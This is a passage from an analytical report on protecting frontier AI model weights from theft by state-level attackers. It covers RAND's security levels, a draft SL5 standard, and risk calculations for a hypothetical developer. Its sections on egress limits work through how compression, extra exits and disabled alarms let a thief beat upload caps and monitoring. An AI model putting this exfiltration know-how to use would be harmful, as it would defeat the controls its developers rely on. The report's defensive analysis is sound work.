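A developer can get most of the way to SL3 by adding controls to its existing systems. This approach stops working at SL4, where RAND assumes an attacker with many zero-days. Monitoring software and a few extra layers may stop an attacker who knows two secret flaws, but one who knows fifty can probably get past each layer in turn. RAND proposes shrinking the part of the system that an attacker could reach until people can review, harden and test all of it, often by hand. It warned that this would reduce productivity and convenience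 far more than the lower levels do.

RAND wanted SL5 to match the protection the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. At that level, nobody can recover a lost encryption key, because a recovery system would be another way in for attackers. Engineers may not plug an outside device into the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products can't defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, so several items on its SL5 list still need to be developed.

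The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues turns part of that list into specific requirements. It has 43 controls in 10 of the NIST catalogue's families. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to.

In the draft's design, all work on the protected models happens on a network with no link to the outside world. The weights sit in smaller and stricter networks inside it, called Weight Enclaves. (These are sections of a data centre, unlike the enclaves inside chips.)

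| Part | What the draft requires | Why it takes years | What it costs researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | No outside connections; each Weight Enclave stays within one facility | Developers have to redesign how they train models and move data | No interactive coding next to the weights; training across several sites may become impractical |
| Buildings | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling; shielding against stray radio signals; double-door entrances; windows only where safety codes demand them | Most sites need new construction | No wireless devices, cameras or video calls in secure areas |
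| Chips | Built-in keys, memory that the host computer can't read, tamper protection | Chip makers have to design these features in | Fewer suitable chips to choose from |
| Staff | Five levels of vetting, with constant escorts for anyone below the top level | Companies have to build a vetting system and settle what the law allows | Fewer people can work near the weights |

Nothing on this network is open to the public, so a developer couldn't sell access to a model it protected this way. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly have in mind a company close to automating its own AI research, whose best model would be worth more for internal use than as a product.

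RAND's experts gave widely different estimates of how much these measures would slow research, and they argued most about the ones likely to hurt productivity and collaboration. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage considers a measure that halves the speed of a company's research. Since no leading developer is more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor, he thinks a company couldn't adopt such a measure alone without falling behind.

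According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, if developers continue as they are, they will probably not reach SL5 until after AI research is automated. The model that automates this research would need SL5 protection most, but it would exist before that protection was in place.

### Three controls from the draft

The "Prevent Exfiltration" control in the NIST catalogue, SC-7(10), is probably the easiest to defend with evidence. It only requires organisations to stop data from leaving and to test this at intervals they choose. Thiergart and colleagues add a hardware cap on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, low enough to make theft infeasible even if nobody notices the attempt.

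If Larkfield wants the theft of a tenth of its 1-terabyte model to take at least three years, it has to cap outgoing data at about 1 kilobyte a second, or roughly 15 million words of plain text a day. That is plenty for a research staff to read, but a million customers sharing it would get only 15 words each per day.

An assessor can check such a cap by measuring the hardware and doing the division, without knowing how an attacker might get in. But the draft sets no figure for the cap and allows a developer to have several enclaves. If Larkfield kept the model in three, an attacker inside all of them could take a different third of the data from each and finish in one year. Transfers too large for the cap go by encrypted drive, so the argument also depends on the people who carry the drives.

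PE-2(3), "Restrict Unescorted Access", covers those people. Only staff with the highest of the five clearances may enter a secure area without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Under PS-3, a companion control on vetting, candidates complete a disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances, and people at the two upper levels also have interviews. The company repeats the checks every 13 months for the top level.

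Larkfield could use door records to show that two people were always present, but it would have much more trouble showing that its vetting would catch someone working for a state. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting inherently limited because a company can consult only sources open to private employers. They also don't know how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much staff monitoring is feasible under California's privacy laws, which is a problem for companies based in San Francisco.

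Chips need the most lead time because the maker has to include security features before it sends the final design for manufacture. Under SA-4, "Acquisition Process", a developer writes these features into its contracts for AI accelerators, but Larkfield can't add them to chips it already owns. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on an enclave in the main processor to isolate their memory, whereas under the draft the accelerator would control this isolation itself.

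A signed contract shows only what the chip maker promised. The draft therefore has the developer test a sample of chips before accepting them, for instance by checking that they reject unsigned software. This would catch a feature that doesn't work, but it would probably miss a backdoor that a state had inserted during manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such a backdoor could bypass every other protection.

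### Why nobody can stage a realistic test

Larkfield's six testers put in 84 person-weeks. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for three years would put in 156,000, nearly 1,900 times as much. If a government spent $1 billion on a full rehearsal and the attackers failed, Larkfield would have one failed campaign, which by the earlier formula is compatible with a success rate as high as 95 percent.

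The commercial testers would also lack the right tools. RAND says OC5 attackers have expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and code-breaking has seen gaps this large. IBM had found a powerful technique, differential cryptanalysis, by 1974, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) already knew of it then. Other researchers outside government didn't discover it until the late 1980s. A commercial tester in 1980 could have tried every published attack on a cipher, failed to break it, and still not known whether it could resist this technique. Software flaws can also stay secret for years. RAND cites a study in which the median time between an exploit developer finding a flaw and anyone else finding it was five years.

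A developer can't fill the gap by studying what states have done, because most of that knowledge is classified. Some of Larkfield's staff could get clearances and use the classified material to improve the defences, but Larkfield couldn't give the reasons for those improvements in a safety case for readers without clearances.

Larkfield also can't wait to see whether its defences hold, because it may never find out about a successful theft. Suppose one in ten state thefts is discovered. If Larkfield starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a state has already taken its weights, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 47 percent.

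### What could count as evidence

Government testers would be the closest substitute for a hostile state. Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command attack strategically important AI systems every three months. They would use zero-days, physical intrusion and social engineering, and some tests would start with an employee's credentials. If they stole the weights, that would prove the developer's security inadequate, but a failed attack would be harder to interpret because an agency may save its best methods for real operations.

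The agency could partly avoid this problem by telling Larkfield which machines a top state could probably take over, without revealing how, and starting its test from those machines. Outsiders would still have to trust the agency's choice of machines.

Accreditation is another possibility. The SL5 draft lets companies accredit their own secure buildings, but lists as an open question whether this gives meaningful assurance. An outside accreditor would have less reason to pass a weak building, and a government accreditor could draw on classified knowledge of how states have got into other buildings. The accreditation would cover the building and how the company runs it, but would provide little evidence about flaws in the chips.

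An accreditor also needs a suitable standard. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that existing standards rarely recommend enough protection against leaking signals outside classified settings. It suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and recording where AI hardware needs different ones. NIST has since drafted its own guidance on AI data centres, SP 800-239, and took comments until 25 September 2026. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the final version may be included in government contracts. That would give developers a commercial reason to let an accreditor check their security.

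Intelligence agencies might also supply the evidence about outcomes that developers lack. In *After Mythos*, Rosen and Covino want the US government to track the capabilities of foreign AI models and the NSA to help developers detect threats to their weights. If a foreign laboratory suddenly had a model that behaved exactly like Larkfield's, an agency might notice before Larkfield did. A lack of such reports would be only mildly reassuring, since a careful thief would hide the model.

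None of this would demonstrate that an OC5 attacker would fail. The best available case would probably combine government tests with arguments that hold whatever tools the attacker has, such as those based on the bandwidth cap or on a mathematical proof about a small piece of hardware. RAND's definition of SL5 allows for this, since it requires only a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

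### Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each level of model capability to a set of safeguards, and the company committed to pausing if it couldn't put them in place in time. The policy left the higher levels largely undefined, but Holden Karnofsky has written that people generally took them to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers.

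Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), released on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause and separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. SL4 now appears only among the recommendations, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

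When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the safeguards it had once planned for its most capable models might be impossible without collective action. It illustrated this by quoting RAND's statement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would likely need help from the national security community. The quotation is accurate but supports Anthropic's point less than it seems to, because RAND was describing SL5 in 2024. The level that Anthropic moved to its recommendations is SL4, which RAND expected to be costly but did not call impossible.

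Anthropic could instead have defined its higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy, which is better for anyone who relies on its claims, because an admitted gap is much more informative than a loose standard. The company also set a public, non-binding goal of starting "moonshot R&D" projects on security. Outsiders can check whether it starts them, but a project could start on time and still produce nothing that would stop a state.

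Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it mainly on grounds of feasibility. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to make the weights safe from states by then without pausing for years or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He argued that if only Anthropic did this, less careful companies would take the lead and the world would be no safer.

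He also thought the old commitment was distorting Anthropic's judgement. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold triggers a requirement nobody can meet, staff will be tempted to argue that it hasn't crossed. This matters to anyone reading a safety case, because the same company writes the risk assessment and faces the consequences of an unwelcome answer. He preferred targets that are ambitious but achievable. In his view, ASL-3's goal of making it hard to trick the models into helping with weapons had been such a target, but its security goal had not, because people read it either as achievable but not very ambitious, or as ambitious but out of reach.

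Many critics accept that the target was out of reach but object to how Anthropic presented it. Oliver Habryka, who had earlier challenged the company's promise about corporate espionage, says employees repeatedly told him that Anthropic was aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it couldn't. He says they dismissed him when he called this unrealistic. He thinks a company that can rewrite a commitment whenever it becomes inconvenient hasn't committed to anything. Karnofsky replied to such complaints that he had always expected the policy to change fundamentally and had never counted on companies pausing voluntarily.

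Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first, partly because other companies might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They came to think that dropping the commitment and explaining why was better than either keeping it and falling behind or keeping it and using an escape clause that allowed weaker safeguards if competitors had them. But they add that if the problem really is one of collective action, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

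Karnofsky has the better argument about what Anthropic could achieve by 2028, and the new policy describes the company's position more honestly. But it also removes the main consequence of failure. The old policy would have required a developer without security against nation-state attackers to stop or publicly explain why it was invoking an exception, whereas under the new one Anthropic describes the gap in a risk report and can continue.

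### Is the target achievable at all?

Habryka thinks protection against nation-state attackers has never been achievable, at least without drastic measures. Attackers have had the advantage in computer security for decades, and he argues that practically no large computing project has managed to keep out a determined state. Brundage disagrees with this conclusion but supplies some of the best examples for it. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the US government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's heavily protected uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

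Habryka's more important point concerns the argument that American companies must build powerful AI quickly to stay ahead of China. If China can steal the finished model, much of the lead disappears, and the case for hurrying becomes weaker. On this view, a false belief that the weights will be safe does harm even before anyone steals them, because people make plans that depend on it. It would be wiser to plan for what happens after a theft.

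Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 report, draws almost the opposite conclusion from similar facts. No existing facility could run a frontier model and defend it against a top nation-state attacker, and companies won't build one unprompted, because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and can't risk falling behind their competitors. Nevo therefore wants the US government to lead a two-to-three-year programme. It would begin with small pilot sites and end with government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars, which companies would help to run.

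This plan is attractive because the country wouldn't have to decide now whether to use the protection. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't slow AI research, and that having them ready would be invaluable if a model suddenly became vital to national security. Government involvement would also provide resources that most companies can't get, such as the NSA's certified network encryptors. The plan's weakness is that moving a model into the finished facility will still slow the company down, and a company that refused to accept a slowdown before may refuse again unless the government requires it.

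Brundage makes a narrower claim than Nevo, so it is harder to dismiss. He coined "security doomer", partly as a joke, for people who think protection against states is impossible or not worth the cost. He agrees with them about most of a company's knowledge. An employee can leave with a training technique in her head, and RAND's follow-up report on algorithmic insights found that such insights are much harder to contain than weights, which a company can keep in one place.

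Weights are also very large, and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Researchers mostly need the model's answers, which are small. Brundage compares protecting weights to protecting the private keys behind secure websites. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while billions of people depend on them. He proposes guarding only the few models that justify the expense this way, and he thinks governments and companies can share the cost of working out how.

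The size of the weights also weakens the comparison with Natanz. The saboteurs had to get a small program in, whereas a thief has to get at least 100 gigabytes of Larkfield's model out, past a cap that might allow 1 kilobyte a second. At that rate, even an attacker who had defeated all the software in the building would need more than three years, unless someone carried out a drive.

However, the comparison with keys is also weak, because a key fits on one small device that does a few simple operations, while a frontier model runs across many chips that engineers constantly adjust. Brundage would consider security successful if stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That standard rises as training becomes more expensive, and a model that costs a billion dollars to recreate would justify an attack on the scale of OC5.

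Habryka is probably right about developers' present networks, which thousands of people use and connect to the internet at many points. Brundage's argument applies to something that doesn't exist yet, a frontier model that people can use fully through a very narrow opening. It doesn't take a $10 billion data centre to start testing whether researchers could do good work under those conditions. Rosen and Covino propose a small pilot that would run models under advanced security and measure the cost. The pilot would not prove that the weights were safe from a top state, but it would show how much of the objection to trying is justified.

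## Can the remaining risk of theft be put into numbers?

Larkfield promises to keep the chance of theft by OC3 attackers below 1 percent in 2027. It based that limit on the harm a stolen model could do, so the limit is not evidence of how likely theft is. To check whether it meets the limit, Larkfield has to estimate its residual theft risk, the chance that someone steals the weights despite the controls. The arithmetic is simple, but most of the inputs are hard to find.

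### A simple model

For each class of attacker *i*, let *λᵢ* be the average number of serious attempts a year and *pᵢ* the chance that one attempt succeeds. Their product is the expected number of thefts a year by that class. If attempts arrive at random and succeed or fail independently of each other, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

*P = 1 − exp(−Σ λᵢpᵢ)*

The sum runs over all the classes. The exponential allows for years with more than one theft, and it makes little difference when the sum is small.

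The inputs below are invented. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), a company at level three can't reliably stop skilled government hackers, so the high success rates for OC4 and OC5 fit the recent security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Attacker class | Attempts a year (*λ*) | Chance that one succeeds (*p*) | Expected thefts a year | Chance of at least one theft |
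|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| OC4 | 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 18% |
| OC5 | 0.2 | 70% | 0.14 | 13% |
| All three | | | 0.365 | 31% |

With these inputs, Larkfield could truthfully report a 2.5 percent risk of theft by OC3 attackers. A reader who saw only that figure would underestimate the total risk, which is 31 percent, by a factor of 12. Larkfield could also spend heavily on lowering the figure without making the weights much safer, because stopping every OC3 attack would reduce the total risk only to 29 percent.

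Even 2.5 percent is above Larkfield's limit. With five OC3 attempts a year, each attempt must have no more than a 1 in 500 chance of success to keep the yearly risk below 1 percent.

The total also depends on how much attackers want the model. The table assumes one OC5 attempt every five years. If a new release led a state to try every year, the total would rise to 60 percent, even with no change in Larkfield's defences.

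Independence is the most doubtful assumption, and its effect depends on what the 20 percent for OC4 means. It could mean that each team has its own 20 percent chance of success. With one attempt a year, the chance of an OC4 theft within five years is then 63 percent. Or it could mean that Larkfield sees a 20 percent chance that its system has a hole any OC4 team would find. The five-year figure is then only about 20 percent, because if the first team finds no hole, the others won't either. The two interpretations give fairly similar results for one year but very different ones for five, so Larkfield should specify which it means.

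### What an egress limit does to the estimate

In the risk model, controls lower *λ* or *p*. An egress limit lowers *p* because it slows an attacker who has reached the weights, giving defenders more time to stop the transfer. If the defenders have the same chance *d* of stopping it each day, and the transfer takes *T* days, the attacker finishes with probability *(1 − d)^T*. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study how model size affects the risk.

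The table applies it to a 2-terabyte model, twice the size of Larkfield's.

| Speed of transfer | What leaves | Time needed | Daily chance of detection | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | Whole file | 4.4 hours | 10% | 98% |
| 10 megabits per second | Whole file | 18.5 days | 10% | 14% |
| 10 megabits per second | File compressed to a tenth | 1.9 days | 10% | 82% |
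| 10 megabits per second through each of four exits | Whole file | 4.6 days | 10% | 61% |
| 10 megabits per second | Whole file | 18.5 days | 0.1% | 98% |

Suppose the success rates in the first table assumed that nobody would notice the transfer. Adding the 10-megabit cap and the 10 percent alarm multiplies each rate by 0.14. The risk from OC3 attackers falls from 2.5 to about 0.4 percent, which is within Larkfield's limit, and the total falls from 31 to 5 percent. But if an OC5 team could switch the alarm off, the total would be 16 percent.

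Compression undoes most of this improvement. If the thief can shrink the file to a tenth of its size, the OC3 figure rises back to 2 percent. Brown and colleagues report that attackers could compress a model 16 to 100 times with little loss of quality, because a thief can accept a copy that needs retraining before it is useful. Their evidence is much stronger for the lower end of that range. When they compressed a small open model 16-fold and retrained it, its score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 1.6 percentage points. A model nearly five times larger lost 22 points at slightly milder compression, though they retrained it on a twentieth as much data. The 100-fold figure is based on how closely the compressed weights of a still larger model matched the originals, and they didn't run full evaluations of that model. RAND's advice to assume a tenth of the full size therefore still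 looks sensible, but a cautious developer would also calculate the result for a hundredth.

Extra exits help the thief only if the number of alarms doesn't grow with them. In the table, four exits share one alarm, so the thief finishes in a quarter of the time and usually escapes. If each exit had its own independent alarm with a 10 percent chance of detection a day, the chance of escape would fall back to 14 percent.

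The last row shows that slowing a transfer helps very little unless defenders have a good way to detect it. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1 percent chance of detection per day because they expect attackers to adapt to avoid notice, though they call the value "highly situational". At that rate, a transfer would have to last nearly two years before defenders had a 50 percent chance of catching it.

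The fixed daily chance of detection is a simplification. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that more activity by the attacker might make detection more likely, in which case the 4-hour transfer would be riskier for the thief than the table suggests. It would be more dangerous for Larkfield if the table overstated the chance of detection. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the monitoring software can't detect anything on the thief's route. The chance of escape is then 40 percent instead of 14, and slowing the transfer further can't bring it below 30.

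*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research, 2024) proposed a cap on all the data leaving the servers that answer customers. If the cap were low enough, it would stop even an attacker who had taken over those servers completely. The main difficulty, identified by Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, is that the developer can't set the cap below the amount of data its customers need. Their example is a cap of 100 gigabytes a day, which is close to 10 megabits per second.

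As the paper's title suggests, the defender can use compression too. If a developer compressed its customers' text to a fifth of its size, it could lower the cap by the same factor. The thief would then need nine days instead of two to send out the compressed file, and the chance of escape would fall from 82 to 38 percent.

### Where the inputs could come from

Incident data would be the best source for estimating the risk of theft if there were enough of it. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public theft of weights as of December 2025. Suppose that record covers five developers for three years each, or 15 developer-years. By the usual 95 percent standard, it is compatible with up to 0.2 thefts per developer a year, or an 18 percent chance that a given developer suffers at least one theft in a year. This assumes that every theft becomes public. If only one in ten does, the upper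 limit rises to two thefts per developer a year, so the record rules out almost nothing.

Cyber insurers also have little data on frontier developers, which are very few and attract unusually capable attackers. For an ordinary policy, insurers can set a price from the claims of thousands of similar companies. Those claims could help Larkfield estimate how often the early steps of a theft happen, such as criminals getting hold of staff passwords.

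That field's methods are still helpful. In Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method for expressing cyber risk in money, analysts estimate how often attackers will try, how often an attempt will cause a loss, and how large the loss will be. They usually give ranges, and a computer draws thousands of combinations from them to show the spread of possible results. The model above already includes the first two of these estimates, and Larkfield adds the third when it calculates expected harm.

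Larkfield would convey its uncertainty more honestly by giving ranges. If it thinks the success rate for OC4 could be anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, the total risk of theft ranges from 19 to 49 percent, even with every other input fixed.

*Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) describes a similar workflow for AI systems, in which each control reduces either the frequency or the size of a loss. For weight theft, nearly all the controls have to reduce the frequency, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy.

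Tests are most useful for estimating narrow inputs. Larkfield can't run enough full attack campaigns to measure a success rate of 0.5 percent, since even ten failed campaigns in a row would be compatible with a success rate of 26 percent. But it can measure the chance of detection by repeatedly sending dummy data out of the network. If its monitors catch 3 of 30 one-day trials, the best estimate of daily detection is 10 percent, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 27 percent. The thief's chance of escaping detection over 18.5 days could then be anywhere from 0.3 to 69 percent. If the monitors catch 30 of 300 trials, the plausible range for daily detection narrows to about 7 to 14 percent, and the thief's chance of escaping detection to between 6 and 26 percent. Software can run most of these trials automatically, so this is one of the cheapest ways to improve the estimate.

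Larkfield has to ask experts for the remaining inputs. They can probably answer a narrow question, such as "How often would an analyst dismiss this alert?", better than "How likely is a theft?" But Larkfield then has to multiply the answers together, which compounds the errors. If experts overestimate the probability of each of four steps by 50%, the result is about five times too high.

### Published estimates

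RAND's feasibility scores are not direct estimates of *p*, because they rate single steps of an attack on an average company rather than whole thefts. Each score reflects the attacker's willingness to take that step as well as the ability, so using it as *p* would count some of the attacker's motivation twice, since *λ* already includes it. Each score also represents the most capable attacker in the class.

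The way RAND collected the scores is another reason for caution. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or comments instead of scores. RAND therefore described the results as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than an average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers who contribute most to the total in Larkfield's table. The scores are still useful for deciding which vectors to model.

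In an online discussion, Greenblatt said that RAND's SL5 roughly corresponded to an 80 to 90 percent chance that a top-priority Chinese operation would fail to steal the weights within two years. That works out to a 5 to 11 percent chance of theft each year. A developer could therefore reach SL5 in Greenblatt's sense and still far exceed Larkfield's 1 percent limit if its claim covered OC5 attackers. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that it wasn't reasonable to expect to protect a file in use against such an operation for two years.

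*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about the near future of AI, instead defines each level as a 95 percent chance that the developer defeats an attempt by the matching class of attacker to steal the weights in under two months. This definition agrees with Greenblatt's if an OC5 attacker makes two to four such attempts in two years. If the attacker starts a new attempt every two months, the developer has only a 54 percent chance of preventing theft for two years. The risk at "SL5" can therefore vary widely with how often the attacker tries.

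Dean also estimates that about 0.5 percent of the employees with access to the most sensitive information at leading US companies were already compromised, with the share peaking at 1 percent in 2026. This is several times the 0.1 percent a year assumed earlier for Larkfield's researchers, although Dean counts everyone compromised at one time rather than new cases each year. He compares the starting figure with the share of the Manhattan Project's most important staff who were spies. This comparison is better than no reference, but it comes from a single wartime programme.

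In a discussion below *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka estimated a chance of about 6 percent that a major cloud provider (Microsoft, Google or Amazon) would, within a year, consider it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights. He thought it 50 percent likely that at least one of them had a team capable of doing so. He reasoned that the scandal would be very big but not unprecedented, about the size of Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

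The 6 percent is an estimate of attempts, so it belongs under *λ*. To get a risk of theft, Larkfield has to multiply it by its own guess at the chance of success. If half of such attempts worked, they would add about 0.03 expected thefts a year, more than all the OC3 attackers in the first table. Habryka was also discussing three companies, while Larkfield uses only one provider. His figure is one person's judgement, and Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic doubted that executives would approve such a theft at all. Still, on these figures, counting the provider's executives as insiders could more than double a risk of 2.5 percent.

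### The case for and against using numbers

Critics have good reasons to distrust such estimates. There is no base rate to start from, and the usual way of correcting a bad estimate, comparing it with what happened, doesn't work when a theft can go undetected. A weather forecaster can see whether it rained, but a developer could lose its weights to a state without knowing it and go on reporting a 2 percent chance of theft for years.

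Brown and colleagues partly address undetected theft by embedding a hidden mark in a model's weights that records the time and place of the copy. The mark survived further training and took a fraction of a second to add. If a stolen model turned up, its owner could learn which copy had leaked, which would provide some of the missing incident data. But the owner would need to get hold of the stolen weights, and Brown and colleagues didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark.

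A deeper problem for the model is that attackers adapt. Suppose an OC4 team can choose between three routes with success rates of 20, 18 and 15 percent. If Larkfield closes the best one, the team will switch to the next, and *p* will fall only from 20 to 18 percent. An analyst who treats the routes as independent accidents would predict a much larger improvement. Better defences may also discourage some attackers from trying, so *λ* can change along with *p*. The calculation is reasonable only if Larkfield estimates how attackers will respond to each change.

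A precise-looking number can also make a weak argument seem stronger than it is. If a release depends on the estimated risk being below 1 percent, the staff who choose the inputs will be under pressure to pick ones that keep the estimate below that limit.

Those who favour numbers reply that a developer has to make the same guesses when it uses words. Releasing a model because theft is "unlikely" means accepting some probability of theft, even if nobody writes it down. RAND's phrase "can likely thwart", for example, could mean that the system stops 51 percent of OC4 operations or 95 percent of them. If operations occurred at random and averaged one a year, the annual chance of theft would be 39 percent in the first case and 5 percent in the second. Two experts could agree that the system "can likely thwart" OC4 attackers without noticing that their estimates of the chance of theft differed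 by a factor of eight.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low" but also wrote of this threat, "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". These statements are compatible because the rating depended on its model being unable to automate the research yet. An invented percentage would have added little. A number would have been more useful in August, when the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to ai.rud.is, it did so as a precaution, while acknowledging that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. Readers can't tell from the two labels whether Anthropic now thinks the risk is twice as high or twenty times as high.

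The same blog calls the labels the least interesting part of the August report and prefers its accounts of specific incidents, which someone could show to be false. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to percentages. "The monitors caught 30 of 300 trial transfers" is better evidence than either "theft is unlikely" or "the risk is 0.4 percent".

The critics are right that nobody should treat this model's output as a measurement. But their objections apply equally to a verbal label based on the same evidence, and a reviewer can at least find the weak input in a calculation. Larkfield should give every input as a range and record its source, so that reviewers can tell a measured detection rate from a guess about a foreign government.

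Larkfield can also start with the claim that the risk is below 1 percent and work out what would make it true. The claim holds if OC3 attackers make at most five attempts a year and at most one in 500 succeeds. If Larkfield states these two conditions, reviewers can concentrate on whether its tests and controls make them believable. The conditions still involve guesswork, but stating them makes clear what Larkfield is asking people to accept.

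### From theft to expected harm

Thefts by criminals and by a state may do very different amounts of harm, so the wider safety case needs more than a single probability of theft. For each class of attacker, Larkfield should multiply the expected number of thefts by the harm one theft would cause, then add the results to the harm it expects from the guarded model.

Criminals might post a stolen model online, so for theft by criminals Larkfield can reuse the figure it assumed earlier for a model with no safeguards, which was 50 times *T*. In the risk model by Clymer and colleagues, *T* is the limit on expected harm. Larkfield argues that states would probably keep a stolen model to themselves, so the table uses much smaller figures for theft by states, which are again invented.

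| Attacker class | Expected thefts a year | Harm from one theft | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | 0.025 | 50*T* | 1.25*T* |
| OC4 | 0.2 | 5*T* | 1*T* |
| OC5 | 0.14 | 2*T* | 0.28*T* |
| All three | 0.365 | | 2.53*T* |

OC3 attackers account for 7 percent of the expected thefts but about half of the expected harm from theft. This supports Larkfield's decision to concentrate on them, if its assumption about states is right. The total expected harm is about 3*T*, including the 0.5*T* Larkfield expects from the guarded model, so on these inputs it should not release the model.

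If the egress limit works against all three classes, the total falls to about 0.9*T*, and Larkfield can go ahead with the release. If an OC5 team can switch off the alarm, the total is 1.1*T*, just over the threshold of *T*. The decision would then depend on whether an OC5 team can do this, which Larkfield could investigate before release. But if the thief can compress the model to a tenth of its size, the total is at least 2.6*T*, which is over the threshold whether or not the team can switch off the alarm.

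The harm from a state's theft is the hardest figure in the table to defend. That harm may be small for a model whose main danger is that it helps novices make weapons, but a model that could automate AI research would be far more useful to a state than to a criminal gang. If one OC5 theft of such a model caused 200*T* of harm, OC5 attackers would contribute 28*T*, and a security case limited to OC3 would leave out most of the danger.

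Larkfield also has to decide how long to count the harm from a theft. If it counts only the harm within the year of the claim, a theft in December 2027 would look almost harmless, even though the stolen copy could do a great deal of harm in 2028 and 2029. Larkfield should count the harm until equally capable models are freely available, because from then on the stolen copy would give people little that they couldn't already download.

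## How long does a security claim stay true?

Larkfield's top claim is about 2027, but nearly all of its evidence dates from 2026, when the auditor sampled the approvals, the testers attacked the network, and the experts judged what criminals could do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats the scope in which a safety case is valid as one of the case's four key components. Larkfield's scope runs to 31 December 2027, so the company has to give some reason to think its evidence will still apply then.

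### What goes out of date

Some of the change happens inside the company, in small steps that each look sensible. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, describe a problem in aviation called practical drift, in which people relax protections to get more work done and the system gradually moves away from the approved level of risk. Because no accident follows at first, the relaxed version seems safe. At Larkfield, engineers might let one more program skip the approval rule, or raise one more data quota. They would get even less warning than an airport, because a copied file is harder to notice than a plane leaving the runway.

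Growth can also make a security claim out of date. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it determined in early April that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because it was adding infrastructure so quickly. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. These changes probably made the weights safer, but they also made older evidence obsolete. For example, a penetration test from March would have tested a network that worked quite differently by the summer.

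Staff changes can also make a security claim out of date. If Larkfield's most careful approver leaves, last year's approval records are little evidence of how careful her replacement will be. A newly discovered flaw can undermine a claim even if nothing at the company has changed. ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026) describes weaknesses in online encryption that may have this effect.

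Attackers also improve. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, warns that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets, with fewer resources. This matters for Larkfield's claim because RAND defined OC3 by people, time and money. If ten professionals can now do what took thirty in 2024, an OC3 group is more dangerous than the one RAND's experts scored, even though the definition hasn't changed.

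The three trends in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as ai.rud.is summarises them, each affect a different part of Larkfield's argument:

- The attack surface is growing, which adds copies and suppliers that the existing evidence doesn't cover.
- Attackers' abilities are growing faster than defences mature, which raises the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- Stealing the weights is becoming more attractive as other ways to get an unguarded model close, which raises the number of attempts.

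Larkfield's limit of 1 percent holds if OC3 attackers make five attempts a year and one in 500 succeeds. If they make eight attempts a year and one in 250 succeeds, the risk is about 3 percent, even if Larkfield hasn't changed its settings.

### Larkfield's claim during 2027

Suppose Larkfield has repaired the flaws its testers found and starts the year with good evidence for all five sub-claims.

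| Date | Event | Sub-claims that lose their support | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | The period covered by the audit ends | None | |
| 12 March 2027 | The auditor issues a clean report | None, but the evidence is already ten weeks old | |
| 3 May | Larkfield starts running the model in a third data centre | Copies; Suppliers | A scan and an attestation that include the new site |
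| 14 June | Engineers raise the data quotas tenfold to meet a deadline and forget to lower them | Vectors | The old quotas, or a much faster response |
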